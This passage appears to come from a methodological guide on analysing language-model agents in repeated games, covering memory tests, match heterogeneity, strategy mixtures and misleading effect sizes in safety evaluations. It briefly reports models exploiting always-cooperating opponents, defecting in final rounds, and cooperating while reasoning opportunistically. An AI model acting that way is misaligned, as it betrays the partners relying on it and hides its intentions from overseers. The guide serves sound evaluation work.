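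A simpler check is to vary how many past rounds the agent can see, as Liu and colleagues did. An agent that used only the last round would cooperate at the same rate regardless of how many earlier rounds it saw, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99.1% with one round visible to 23.4% with ten. Several other models cooperated in every round in both conditions, so how many past rounds they use remains unknown.

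A likelihood-ratio test compares a shorter memory with a longer one on the same data. Its statistic is

G = 2 Σ (count) × log(estimated probability with longer memory / estimated probability with shorter memory),

summed over every combination of history and choice. If the shorter memory is sufficient, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra probabilities. For the invented agent, a strategy that ignores history has one cooperation rate, 308/400 or 77%, and a memory-one strategy has four. G is 221 with three degrees of freedom, when anything above 7.8 would be significant at the 5% level.

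We can test in the same way whether an agent responds to the last two rounds or only the last one. Suppose that in a larger experiment, 240 of an agent's choices follow a round of mutual cooperation. The agent cooperates in 180 of the 200 cases where the round before that was also mutual cooperation, and in 28 of the 40 cases where it was not. The rates are 90% and 70%, compared with 86.7% overall. G is 9.6 with one degree of freedom, and p is 0.002, which suggests that the agent remembers more than one round.

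A full test of memory-two against memory-one has 12 degrees of freedom, because it replaces four probabilities with sixteen. With 400 choices, many of the sixteen histories will occur only a few times, and the chi-square approximation becomes unreliable. Goodman (1959), in *On Some Statistical Tests for Mth Order Markov Chains*, showed that different forms of these tests agree in large samples, but they can disagree when counts are small. In that case, the evaluator can simulate many experiments in which an agent with the estimated memory-one strategy faces the same opponents, and count how often G is at least as large as in the data.

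These tests assume that the agent uses the same strategy in every match. If the agent is consistently more hostile in some matches than in others, an older defection helps identify a hostile match, and the agent can appear to have a longer memory than it does. A significant result is therefore a reason to reject a single memory-one strategy for all matches, but it doesn't show which alternative is right.

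Anderson and Goodman also give a test of whether the probabilities equal specified numbers, which can show whether an agent follows a named strategy. A single deviation rules out strict tit for tat, so it is more useful to compare the agent with a version that sometimes makes mistakes. If tit for tat made a mistake in 5% of rounds, the probability that it would cooperate after at least 8 of 20 exploitations would be about 3 in a million. The invented agent is clearly more forgiving than that, provided the 20 occasions don't come from just a few matches.

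### Drift and the last round

An agent's response to the same previous round may change during a match as it learns about its opponent. *Tracking Representations* shows one match in which the DeepSeek model faced an opponent that always cooperated. The model cooperated in the first seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23. The experiment as a whole suggests that the model changed its response because of what it had learned. Early in these matches it often failed to recognise that its opponent always cooperated, and it became more likely to exploit the opponent as it became surer of this. A table of responses to the previous round would not show this learning. It would show cooperation after 6 of 7 rounds of mutual cooperation, which could be misread as a random one-in-seven chance of defecting.

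To check for drift, the evaluator can tabulate early and late rounds separately and compare the rates after each outcome. Anderson and Goodman's test of constant transition probabilities is a formal version of this comparison, with four degrees of freedom for two halves and four outcomes. A match bootstrap of the differences avoids the assumption that all matches are alike.

If the agent knows which round it is playing, the last round needs to be analyzed separately. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of choices in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. When Pal and colleagues announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but in no earlier round, while the other four models cooperated in every round.

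In those games, GPT-5 always cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth. A pooled table would show it cooperating after 8 of every 9 rounds of mutual cooperation, or 89%. A simulated agent with that probability would complete a ten-round match without defecting only 35% of the time, and most of its first defections would come before the last round. Leaving the final round out of the table and reporting it separately distinguishes the steady cooperation from the last-round defection.

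### Long-run rates and match length

Transition probabilities also determine how often an agent defects over a whole match. In the simplest case only the agent's own last move matters. Suppose that after cooperating it defects with probability a = 0.02, and that after defecting it defects again 90% of the time, so it returns to cooperation with probability b = 0.10. In the long run, the share of rounds with a defection, π, stays constant from one round to the next:

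π = (1 − π)a + π(1 − b), which gives π = a/(a + b) = 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%.

A match that begins with cooperation takes a while to approach this rate. The probability of a defection in round t is π(1 − λᵗ⁻¹), where λ = 1 − a − b = 0.88, and the average over m rounds is

π × [1 − (1 − λᵐ)/(m(1 − λ))].

| Rounds in the match | Average defection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 20 | 10.3% |
| 50 | 13.9% |
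| 100 | 15.3% |
| No end | 16.7% |

The agent follows the same rule in every row. If one laboratory runs ten-round matches and another runs hundred-round matches, the second will report more than twice as many defections from an identical agent. Comparing only the first ten rounds of each experiment would remove the difference, as long as the agents had the same information about when the match would end. Reporting a and b would also show whether an agent starts defecting often, or starts rarely but continues for a long time, which the average does not show.

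In most games, the agent's choices also depend on the partner's moves, so calculating its long-run defection rate requires its four transition probabilities and the partner's strategy. The invented agent would eventually defect in 9% of rounds against a partner that always cooperates, 41% against tit for tat and 86% against a partner that always defects. If the memory-one assumption holds, an evaluator can therefore use the transition probabilities to predict the agent's behaviour against untested partners.

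Such predictions are also uncertain because some of the probabilities behind them are estimated from rare outcomes. The agent cooperated after 10% of rounds with mutual defection, with an interval from 5% to 20%. Lowering this probability from 20% to 5%, with the other three fixed, raises the predicted defection rate against tit for tat from 28% to 57%. An evaluator who reports a long-run rate should recalculate it in each bootstrap resample of the matches, so that its interval reflects the errors in all four probabilities.

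## Telling a response to history from lasting differences between matches

An agent's choices can be correlated with what happened in the previous round for two reasons. Under state dependence, earlier choices affect the present one. Under heterogeneity, some matches are more cooperative than others throughout, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Standard errors calculated by match are valid in both cases, but an evaluator who wants to change the agent's behaviour needs to know which explanation applies. If one defection causes later ones, preventing it could keep the match cooperative, but if some matches are hostile from the start, the evaluator has to find out why.

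### How pooling invents a response

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 90% in every round of half its matches and 10% in every round of the rest. It ignores the history completely. Out of 200 pairs of adjacent rounds, half from each kind of match, the expected counts are:

| | Cooperated again after cooperating | Cooperated after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative matches** | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
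| **Hostile matches** | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| **All matches** | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Within each kind of match, the agent's previous choice makes no difference to whether it cooperates. When the matches are pooled, the agent seems 64 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, because most of its cooperation comes from cooperative matches.

The same sorting looks like reciprocity when both players share a match type, as two copies of a model might if they received the same ambiguous prompt. Suppose neither player responds to past moves, and both cooperate 90% of the time in half the matches and 10% of the time in the rest. In the pooled data, each cooperates 82% of the time after its partner cooperated and 18% after its partner defected. A full transition table would show cooperation rates of 89% after mutual cooperation, 50% after either player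 defected alone and 11% after mutual defection, which could be mistaken for a sensible strategy.

A partner that copies the agent's moves has a similar effect even without a shared type, as the section on regression showed. Tit for tat is such a partner, and Affonso's reciprocity rates pool matches against it with matches against many other opponents. Part of the apparent reciprocity could therefore be due to sorting.

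Han and colleagues separated persistence from reciprocity in their transition rates. Persistence is the average difference in cooperation between rounds after the agent itself cooperated and rounds after it defected. Reciprocity is the same difference for the partner's previous move. Qwen3 had the largest persistence, at 75 percentage points. But these rates pool agents with different personas, and Qwen3 cooperated 7.2% of the time under the cooperative persona and 79.8% under the selfish one. Pooling would have produced a persistence of 54 points even if Qwen3 had chosen independently in every round at those two rates.

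The personas are less of a problem for reciprocity. Han and colleagues used all four combinations of the two players' personas equally often, so a partner's persona gives no information about the agent's own. Calculating the rates separately for each persona would also remove the personas' contribution to persistence. This works for any difference the evaluator recorded, such as language or prompt wording, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how the model happened to read an ambiguous instruction.

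### How short matches hide a response

An obvious remedy for unrecorded differences is to calculate the transition rates within each match and then average them over matches. In short matches, this produces the opposite error. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, illustrate it with three flips of a fair coin:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
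|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | undefined |
| TTH | 0 | undefined |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 1 |

The eight possible sequences of three fair coin flips are equally likely. In six of them, at least one flip follows a head. The share of heads among those flips averages 5/12 over the six sequences, although the probability of a head is always 1/2. The average is too low because it weights each sequence equally, so HHH, with two heads after heads, counts no more than THT, with a single tail after a head. Pooling the flips that follow a head gives 4 heads out of 8, which matches the true probability.

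A short calculation gives the size of the error for a match of n rounds in which the agent cooperates k times, in random order. If one round is a cooperation, the other n − 1 rounds contain k − 1 cooperations, so the expected cooperation rate after cooperating is (k − 1)/(n − 1). After a defection, the other rounds still contain all k, and the expected rate is k/(n − 1). The difference is

(k − 1)/(n − 1) − k/(n − 1) = −1/(n − 1).

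When an agent's choices are independent, its cooperation rate within a match is lower on average after it has cooperated than after it has defected. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that this holds whatever the probability of cooperating, in matches where both rates can be calculated. The average difference is −11 percentage points for ten rounds and −5 for twenty. Such an agent will therefore seem to alternate slightly, and a persistent agent will seem less persistent than it is.

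Pooling avoids this error because it weights each match by how often the agent faced the outcome, but it brings back the sorting problem when matches differ.

The error is larger for longer streaks. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky asked 26 college basketball players to take up to 100 shots each. The players scored on 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not significant, and the "hot hand" became a textbook example of an illusion. But a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would on average show a difference of −8 points over 100 shots. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the average difference rose from 3 to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. Over only 40 shots, the same player's expected difference is −20 points, so an evaluator who studies what an agent does after three defections in a row could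 easily miss a strong response.

### Fixed effects in short matches

Regression has the same problem. A fixed-effects model gives every match its own intercept, which removes all lasting differences between matches. *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) derives the error this causes when the previous outcome is a predictor. The error disappears as the matches get longer, but not as the number of matches grows. The course notes *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models* show that with three periods and no true dependence, the estimate converges to −0.5. Miller and Sanjurjo's formula gives the same number for n = 3.

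The next table shows what a linear fixed-effects regression would find with very many matches, if each match begins at its own long-run cooperation rate:

| Rounds per match | Estimate when the true effect is 0 | Estimate when the true effect is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

A pooled regression errs in the other direction, making persistence look too high. *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python*, a tutorial that uses employment data from 140 British firms, reports a pooled estimate of 0.962, which is too high because some firms are always larger than others. If matches differ only in their overall level of cooperation, the true persistence should lie between the pooled and fixed-effects estimates, apart from sampling error. For the agent that cooperates 90% of the time in some matches and 10% in others, ten-round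 matches would give a pooled estimate of 0.64 and a fixed-effects estimate of −0.11. This range contains the true value, 0, but is too wide to be much use.

### Shuffling the order of choices

A permutation test avoids the short-match error. The analyst calculates the average difference between the agent's cooperation rates after cooperating and after defecting. The analyst then shuffles the order of the agent's choices within each match, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. Shuffling doesn't change how often the agent cooperated in each match, so lasting differences between matches remain in the shuffled data. The short-match error affects the real and shuffled data equally. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the agent did not cooperate at a constant rate within each match.

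A significant test result does not establish state dependence, because an agent that drifts from cooperation to defection also produces long runs of the same choice. Similarly, Miller and Sanjurjo note that hot-hand shooting could mean that success makes further success more likely or that a player's ability rises for unrelated reasons. The test is also harder to apply to responses to the partner. A partner that reacts to the agent would have moved differently if the agent's choices had come in another order, so the analyst would have to recalculate the partner's moves after every shuffle, which is possible only if the partner follows a known rule.

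Low power is another concern. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) sets out a formal framework for testing several sequences at once and calculating the power of such tests. With 20 matches of ten rounds each, an evaluator would have 80% power to detect persistence only if it were roughly 20 percentage points or more, even if the agent cooperated about half the time in every match. Power would be lower if many matches were nearly all cooperation or all defection.

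### Randomising the partner's moves

An experiment can distinguish a response to history from lasting differences between matches more directly than a statistical correction can. If the program draws each of the partner's moves at random, with the same probability in every match, those moves are unrelated to the match type, the prompt and everything the agent has done. If the agent's cooperation rate then differs depending on whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, the agent must be responding to the partner. The agent that cooperates 90% of the time in half its matches and 10% in the other half would cooperate 50% of the time after either move, which correctly shows no response.

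Randomising the partner's moves requires no assumption about the agent's strategy or about how matches differ, but it makes only some comparisons valid. Among rounds in which the agent cooperated, the partner's simultaneous move is still random, so the evaluator can compare how often the agent cooperates after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperates after being exploited. Comparing rounds after the agent cooperated with rounds after it defected would again mix responses to history with lasting differences between matches, because nobody randomised the agent's own moves. The result may also not hold for a partner that plays more consistently. Affonso's public data set includes matches against a random opponent, so an analyst could calculate reciprocity for those matches alone.

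With language models, an evaluator can also randomise the history itself. The evaluator copies the log of a match up to some round, changes one move in the copy and lets both versions continue. The two branches have the same prompt, persona and earlier moves, so the average difference between them measures the effect of the changed move on the rest of the match, including its effect through later moves. Each original match provides one difference, so the match-level tests from earlier sections apply.

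Branching can also measure the effect of the agent's own past moves, which a random partner cannot. Pal and colleagues' direct questions are a one-round version of this. The evaluator has to assume that the model responds to a move written into its history as it would to one it chose. This is doubtful if the log also contains the model's earlier reasoning, which may contradict the edited move.

### Dynamic mixed models and the first round

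When the matches are over and nobody can run more, the analyst has to separate the two causes with a model. A dynamic mixed model adds the previous round to an ordinary mixed model:

logit P(yᵢₜ = 1) = β₀ + γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δxᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + uᵢ.

Here yᵢₜ is 1 if the agent cooperates in round t of match i, and xᵢₜ is 1 if its partner does. The coefficient γ measures persistence, δ measures the response to the partner, and uᵢ is the agent's lasting tendency to cooperate in match i.

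Round 1 has no previous round, so analysts often drop it. The model then treats the opening move as unrelated to uᵢ. In the example with 90% and 10% matches, nine in ten of the matches that open with cooperation are 90% matches, but the model uses the same mix of matches after either opening. It therefore attributes some of the resulting difference in later cooperation to γ, and would attribute all of it to γ if every match had only two rounds. The error shrinks in longer matches because later choices provide more information about uᵢ.

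The economist James Heckman proposed a solution in 1981. The first round gets its own equation,

logit P(yᵢ₁ = 1) = α₀ + α₁uᵢ,

and the analyst fits both equations together. In employment surveys, this equation is only an approximation, because people's working lives began before the survey did. A match with an empty history has a true first round, so the method suits repeated games well.

Jeffrey Wooldridge suggested a simpler alternative in 2005. Instead of explaining the opening move, the analyst describes how uᵢ depends on it:

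uᵢ = a₀ + a₁yᵢ₁ + vᵢ.

Substituting this into the main equation gives a mixed model that standard software can fit, with the opening move as an extra predictor in every later round.

Both methods assume that each match's tendency stays constant and that these tendencies follow a particular distribution across matches, usually a normal one. A normal distribution fits poorly when most matches are nearly all cooperation or nearly all defection (see the section on regression). Assuming a few discrete types of match may then work better.

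A partner that reacts only to visible moves causes no further difficulty, because its moves depend on uᵢ only through choices already in the data. But if the partner is another copy of the model and shares the hidden tendency, its moves are also evidence about uᵢ. The analyst then has to model both players' choices together, including their opening moves, or the shared tendency will inflate δ and look like reciprocity.

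### Comparing matches with the same total

Conditional likelihood removes uᵢ without assuming a distribution for it. Consider a model with persistence but no response to the partner, and write C for cooperation and D for defection. The four-round sequences CCDD and CDCD both begin with cooperation, end with defection and contain two cooperations. Writing out their probabilities shows that every term containing uᵢ cancels, and

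P(CCDD) / P(CDCD) = exp(γ).

Without persistence, CCDD and CDCD are equally likely in every match, however cooperative or hostile it is. If an evaluator found 60 matches with CCDD and 20 with CDCD, the estimate of exp(γ) would be about 3, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.0, meaning that having just cooperated would roughly triple the odds of cooperating again.

Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou extended this method in 2000 to models with other predictors. In four-round data, their estimator relies on matches where those predictors have equal or nearly equal values in the third and fourth rounds, so it cannot include a separate effect for each round number. It also requires predictors that do not react to the agent's choices, which rules out the moves of most partners in a repeated game, though not those of a partner that moves at random.

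The method uses only matches in which the agent switches choices. In the running example, the agent makes the same choice in every round of 13 of the 20 matches, so those matches would contribute nothing.

Such matches limit every other method too. Version B defected in all 20 rounds of match 2. It may have been hostile throughout, or it may have defected by chance in the first round and then repeated itself. Both explanations predict the same record. A mixed model will still attribute the defections partly to γ and partly to uᵢ, but for matches like this one, the split depends largely on the assumed distribution. To distinguish the two explanations, the evaluator could give Version B the same prompt with its first-round move changed to cooperation, and see whether it still defects.

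### Mixtures of strategies

A strategy mixture covers both causes at once. Each strategy specifies a response to history, and different matches may follow different strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette used this approach in their 2011 experiments with students. Adapted to language models, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette used six: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that answers a defection with two rounds of defection.
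2. For each match and each strategy, work out what the strategy would have chosen in every round, given the moves that both players had actually made by then. Count the rounds in which the agent did the same.
3. Assume that an agent follows its strategy in each round with probability β and does the opposite by mistake otherwise. If strategy k agrees with aᵢₖ of the nᵢ choices in match i, the probability of those choices is

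   Lᵢₖ = β^aᵢₖ × (1 − β)^(nᵢ − aᵢₖ).

4. Write φₖ for the share of matches that follow strategy k. Find the shares and the β that maximise the product over all matches of Σₖ φₖLᵢₖ.
5. Calculate the probability that match i follows strategy k, which is φₖLᵢₖ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all strategies. Use a match bootstrap for the uncertainty of the shares.

When the players are people, the unit in step 2 is the player instead of the match, because people remember earlier matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette assumed that each student kept one strategy, and used only matches that began after 110 rounds of play, when behaviour had probably settled. Always defect and tit for tat together accounted for 80% of the data. In every treatment, they could not reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that students used only these two strategies.

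### Which strategies to include

If the true strategy is missing from the list, the method assigns its share of players to the listed strategies closest to it. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, argued that this had happened. In four experiments with people, he found that behaviour was summarised well by a "semi-grim" strategy, which cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomises when only one player defected. For one treatment of the 2011 experiments, his approach assigned 90% of players to a single semi-grim strategy, while an earlier mixture estimate had assigned 55% to tit for tat.

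The disagreement is again about heterogeneity. If players cooperate 40% of the time after being exploited, each may be randomising, or 40% of them may always forgive while the rest never do. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at how a player responds to repeated exploitation within the same match. In one version of the previous section's example, the hypothetical agent forgave 40% of exploitations overall but all seven in one match. If it had randomised at 40% throughout, the probability of its forgiving all seven in a given match would have been only 0.2%.

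In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) reanalysed 12 experiments, allowing for differences between players. They started from unrestricted memory-one strategies instead of a list of named ones, and found three types of player. Defectors defected with high probability in every round. Cautious and strong cooperators both played semi-grim strategies, but differed in how often they cooperated in the first round.

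Evaluators of language models should be careful about adopting semi-grim from this work. Two copies of a model that share a match type and ignore the history could still produce a semi-grim pattern, cooperating 89% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after either mixed outcome, and 11% after mutual defection. This is less of a problem in experiments that pair people at random, but copies of one model given the same prompt could easily share a tendency.

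Calling semi-grim "non-reciprocal" can also mislead. Breitmoser did so in an earlier version of the paper because semi-grim players cooperate equally often after being exploited and after exploiting their partner. Han and colleagues point out that the difference between those two rates equals persistence minus reciprocity, so a difference of zero means only that persistence and reciprocity are equal. For example, a semi-grim agent might cooperate 95% of the time after mutual cooperation, 35% after only one player cooperated, and 5% after mutual defection. Its partner's cooperation then raises its own cooperation rate by 45 percentage points on average.

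Theory offers little help in choosing the list. A review by Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) found that theoretical models describe well when people cooperate, but are poor at predicting which strategies they use in indefinitely repeated games. Researchers can also ask the players. In *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010) had people design strategies that then played in their place. Asking for strategies had a negligible effect on behaviour, and the strategies people designed included tit for tat and grim trigger. But a format that accepts only fixed rules would miss randomised ones. Pal and colleagues avoid that restriction by asking questions repeatedly, which measures a probability for each outcome.

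### Why ten rounds are rarely enough

Even with the right list of candidate strategies, a match can identify a player's strategy only if it reaches situations in which the candidates choose different moves. For example, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift both cooperate after mutual cooperation, so a match in which both players always cooperate cannot distinguish them.

Suppose that the partner defects once, in round 4, and the agent defects in round 5 but cooperates in the other nine rounds. Tit for tat would make the same ten choices. The strategies always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift would each make one different choice. If these three strategies and always defect are equally common and agents make mistakes in 5% of rounds, the probability that the agent plays tit for tat is 90%. With mistakes in 20% of rounds, it is 67%.

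More rounds help distinguish two strategies only if the strategies predict different choices in those rounds. If an agent makes mistakes 20% of the time, each choice that fits tit for tat but not win-stay lose-shift multiplies the odds in favour of tit for tat by four. If the two strategies start out equally likely, the probability of tit for tat rises above 95% once three more choices fit tit for tat than fit win-stay lose-shift. This takes an average of about five rounds in which the predictions differ, and a cooperative match may have none.

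Han and colleagues' data show that ten rounds establish little about which strategy an agent follows. They compared each agent's ten choices with always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. When this comparison did not settle the label, they used a small neural network, trained on simulated play of the same four rules, to assign the closest one. Of the 2,277 tit-for-tat labels, 94.6% were given to play that matched none of the four rules exactly. The share was 97.1% for win-stay lose-shift, 64.4% for always defect and 39.6% for always cooperate. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances and do not claim to have identified strategies.

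On simulated data, the network recognised 98.5% of strategies at the error rates it had trained on, and 81% when the simulated players made mistakes in 20% of rounds. But every simulated player followed one of the four rules, and the network had no label for a player that followed none. The simulated players also faced random opponents, which lead to informative situations more often than a cooperative copy of the same model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest rule in slightly more than two of ten rounds on average, just above the highest error rate tested. Even an agent that tossed a fair coin in every round against a random opponent would depart from the nearest rule in at most two of ten rounds about a fifth of the time.

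An analyst can check a fitted mixture by simulating matches from it and comparing them with the real ones, for example in how often agents switch choices and how many matches contain only one kind of choice. The analyst can also add a strategy that ignores history and cooperates at a fixed rate. If much of tit for tat's estimated share moves to this strategy, the evidence for reciprocity was weak.

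### Choosing a method

1. Decide whether the conclusion depends on the distinction. Comparing the average defection rates of two versions does not require it. Predicting what happens after a changed move, or against a new partner, does.
2. If new matches are affordable, run an experiment. Use a partner that moves at random to measure the response to the partner, and branched histories to measure the effect of the agent's own moves or of a single betrayal.
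3. If the data are already fixed, split them by every recorded difference, such as prompt, persona, language and opponent. Calculate transition rates within each group by pooling rounds, not by averaging the rates of short matches.
4. Within these groups, compare the pooled and fixed-effects estimates of persistence. If both lead to the same practical conclusion, a more complicated model is unnecessary. Use the shuffling test to check whether a constant rate in each match could explain the data.
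5. If the two estimates lead to different conclusions, fit a dynamic mixed model that includes the first round. Replace the normal distribution with a few match types if most matches contain only one kind of choice, and model both players together if they may share a tendency. If many matches contain switches and the other predictors do not react to the agent, use conditional likelihood as a check.
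6. Use a strategy mixture only if the question is about strategies and the matches often reach situations in which the candidates disagree. Report how many matches did so, and repeat the analysis with a different list.
7. Before trusting any of these models, simulate two agents, one that responds to history and one that only differs between matches, with the same number and length of matches as the real data. If the method cannot tell the simulated agents apart, report that the data do not settle the question.

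## How round-level effect sizes mislead judgements about safety

An evaluation usually leads to a decision, such as whether to release a model, and the decision depends on how large and how certain a difference looks. In the running example, both analyses found that version B defected 20 percentage points more often than version A. The round-level analysis was wrong only in its interval, which ran from 12 to 28 points instead of −17 to 57.

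False certainty can also lead an evaluator to miss a danger. Suppose cooperation collapses in 10% of matches with version A and 30% with the new version, B, and the evaluator runs only five matches with each. There is a 10% chance that none of the ten matches collapses. Each version would then defect in about 2% of its 100 rounds, and a round-level interval would put the difference between them within about 4 points of zero. The evaluator would confidently report that B is no worse than A, when its true defection rate is about 20 points higher.

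In other cases the effect size itself misleads, because it depends on how long the match is, how the players react to a first defection, or whether a rare event happened.

### Standardised effects and match length

Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation to compare results that have different scales. The ratio is called Cohen's d, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a repeated game, the analyst can divide by the standard deviation of single choices or by the standard deviation of match rates. Match rates vary less, because averaging over a match evens out some of the randomness, so d is larger by match than by round:

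d by match = d by round × √(m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]).

The fraction under the root is the number of independent observations that a match of m rounds is worth. Suppose one agent defects in 45% of rounds and another in 55%, which gives a d of 0.2 by round. By match, d depends on the intraclass correlation ρ and the number of rounds:

| Rounds per match | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
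| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

The difference is ten percentage points in every cell. With ρ = 0.05, a laboratory that runs 100-round matches could call it large, and one that analyses single choices would call it small. The match-level d is useful for planning, but it doesn't measure how much harm an agent does. With a d of 0.82, each condition would need about 23 matches of 100 rounds for 80% power.

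Published data show how badly d can rank effects. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations between runs of up to 500 rounds. Dividing three of their drops in cooperation by the combined standard deviation of the two conditions gives:

| Model and game | Two past rounds visible | Eighty visible | Drop in points | d by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 37.8% ± 0.9 | 34.8% ± 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
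| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods | 74.0% ± 3.3 | 53.0% ± 5.9 | 21.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 82.6% ± 0.2 | 45.8% ± 24.0 | 36.8 | 2.2 |

Mistral has the smallest drop but the largest d, because its runs were nearly identical. Percentage points are a much better unit for judging safety. Odds ratios also need care, because a mixed model's within-match odds ratio is larger than the odds ratio for average rates.

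### Small tendencies and large differences

Suppose an agent cooperates until it slips once, and then never cooperates again. If it slips with probability s in each round, its average defection rate over m rounds is

1 − (1 − s)[1 − (1 − s)ᵐ]/(ms).

The next table compares a version that slips with probability 1% and a version that slips with probability 5%.

| Rounds in the match | Defection rate, 1% slips | Defection rate, 5% slips | Difference in points |
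|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 5 | 3% | 14% | 11 |
| 20 | 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 100 | 37% | 81% | 44 |
| 500 | 80% | 96% | 16 |

Over 20 rounds, a 4-point difference in the tendency to slip becomes a 29-point difference in behaviour. Over 500 rounds, the gap narrows because both versions usually stop cooperating early. A reader could then conclude that they are about equally bad, although one slips five times as often. Partners can also widen the difference. If each version plays a copy of itself, and both copies give up on cooperation as soon as either slips, the 20-round rates are 18% and 58%.

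Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company deploying the agent in 20-round interactions with similar partners should look at the 10% and 39%, because its customers experience every defection, including those that follow from the first. A researcher who wants to know whether training changed the model's disposition should compare the 1% and 5%, and separately measure how often the agent returns to cooperation. If the company could restart the interaction after each defection, the worse version's defection rate would fall from 39% to 5% without changing the model.

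The evaluator estimates the tendency to slip by dividing the number of first defections by the number of rounds up to and including them. If a match has no defections, all its rounds are included in the divisor. This method assumes that all matches share the same tendency. It also uses much less data than the average rate appears to. Ten 20-round matches with the safer version would contain about two first defections, too few for a precise estimate.

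Feedback may account for part of the drop that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B, from 92% cooperation with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. An agent that defects after 1% of its cooperative rounds and returns to cooperation after 12% of its defections will defect about 8% of the time in the long run. If those rates change to 4% and 1%, it will defect 80% of the time. Changes of 3 and 11 percentage points in the response to a single round could thus lower cooperation by about 70 points. Anyone relying on the agent would still face the full drop, but it would not mean that the model had become hostile in most of its decisions.

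One-shot tests avoid this amplification. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same. The scenarios have no history of earlier rounds, so one bad choice can't cause the next. In the 490 scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1. That 54-point gap is a difference in tendency, and it doesn't show what either model would do after a betrayal. Even a 2% failure rate is less reassuring in a long interaction, where an agent has many chances to fail.

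Even one-shot scenarios may not be independent of each other. Cobben and colleagues derived theirs from 604 documented AI risks and turned many of those risks into several games, so the overall average is based on at most 604 separate risks. Their error figures are standard deviations over five reruns of the same subset of scenarios, which measure how much a model's answers vary, not how much the result would change with other scenarios.

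### Betrayals that nobody has seen

Suppose an agent plays 20 matches of 50 rounds and never betrays its partner. If n independent observations contain no event, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the event's probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Counting rounds gives n = 1,000 and a bound of 0.3% of rounds, while counting matches gives n = 20 and a bound of about 14% of matches.

The two bounds agree if rounds are independent, because a 0.3% chance of defection in each of 50 rounds gives a 14% chance of at least one defection per match. If the agent's behaviour varies between matches, the round-level bound can be far too low. For example, an agent might turn hostile at the start of one match in ten and defect throughout it. Its true defection rate would be 10% of rounds, over thirty times the round-level bound, yet there would be a 12% chance of seeing no defections in 20 matches.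 The match-level bound holds in both cases.

Even where the 0.3% figure is valid, it is easy to misread, because few people who see "at most 0.3%" will realize that it can mean one partner in seven.

A test needs 299 matches without a betrayal to get the match-level bound below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. A system within the second bound could still betray a thousand partners a year if it took part in a million interactions. The bounds apply only to the prompts, partners and match lengths in the test.

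When betrayals are too rare to count, evaluators can look for warning signs that occur more often. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separately scored the moves, written reasoning and messages of 11 models in 24 games. It describes agents that cooperated while reasoning opportunistically. Such reasoning is useful evidence about agents that have not yet betrayed anyone, but estimating risk from it would require knowing how often it leads to betrayal.

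### Turns and games in a nuclear-crisis simulation

Payne's simulation has all of these problems. Three models played 21 games totalling 329 turns and made about 650 choices. The paper and its appendices contain many tables but no significance tests or confidence intervals. Payne acknowledges that 21 games, though enough to identify major patterns, are too few for robust confidence in every finding.

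Some of the claims count games and others count turns or single actions:

| Claim | What Payne counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude was the strongest player | Games | 8 wins in 12 |
| The aggressor has an advantage | Games | 10 wins in 18 |
| Deadlines transformed GPT-5.2 | Games | 0 wins in 4 without a deadline, 6 in 8 with one |
| Claude forecast its opponents best | Turns | Average error of 85 points on the escalation scale, against 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini |
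| Gemini's signals were least reliable | Turns | Action matched signal 50% of the time, against 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2 |
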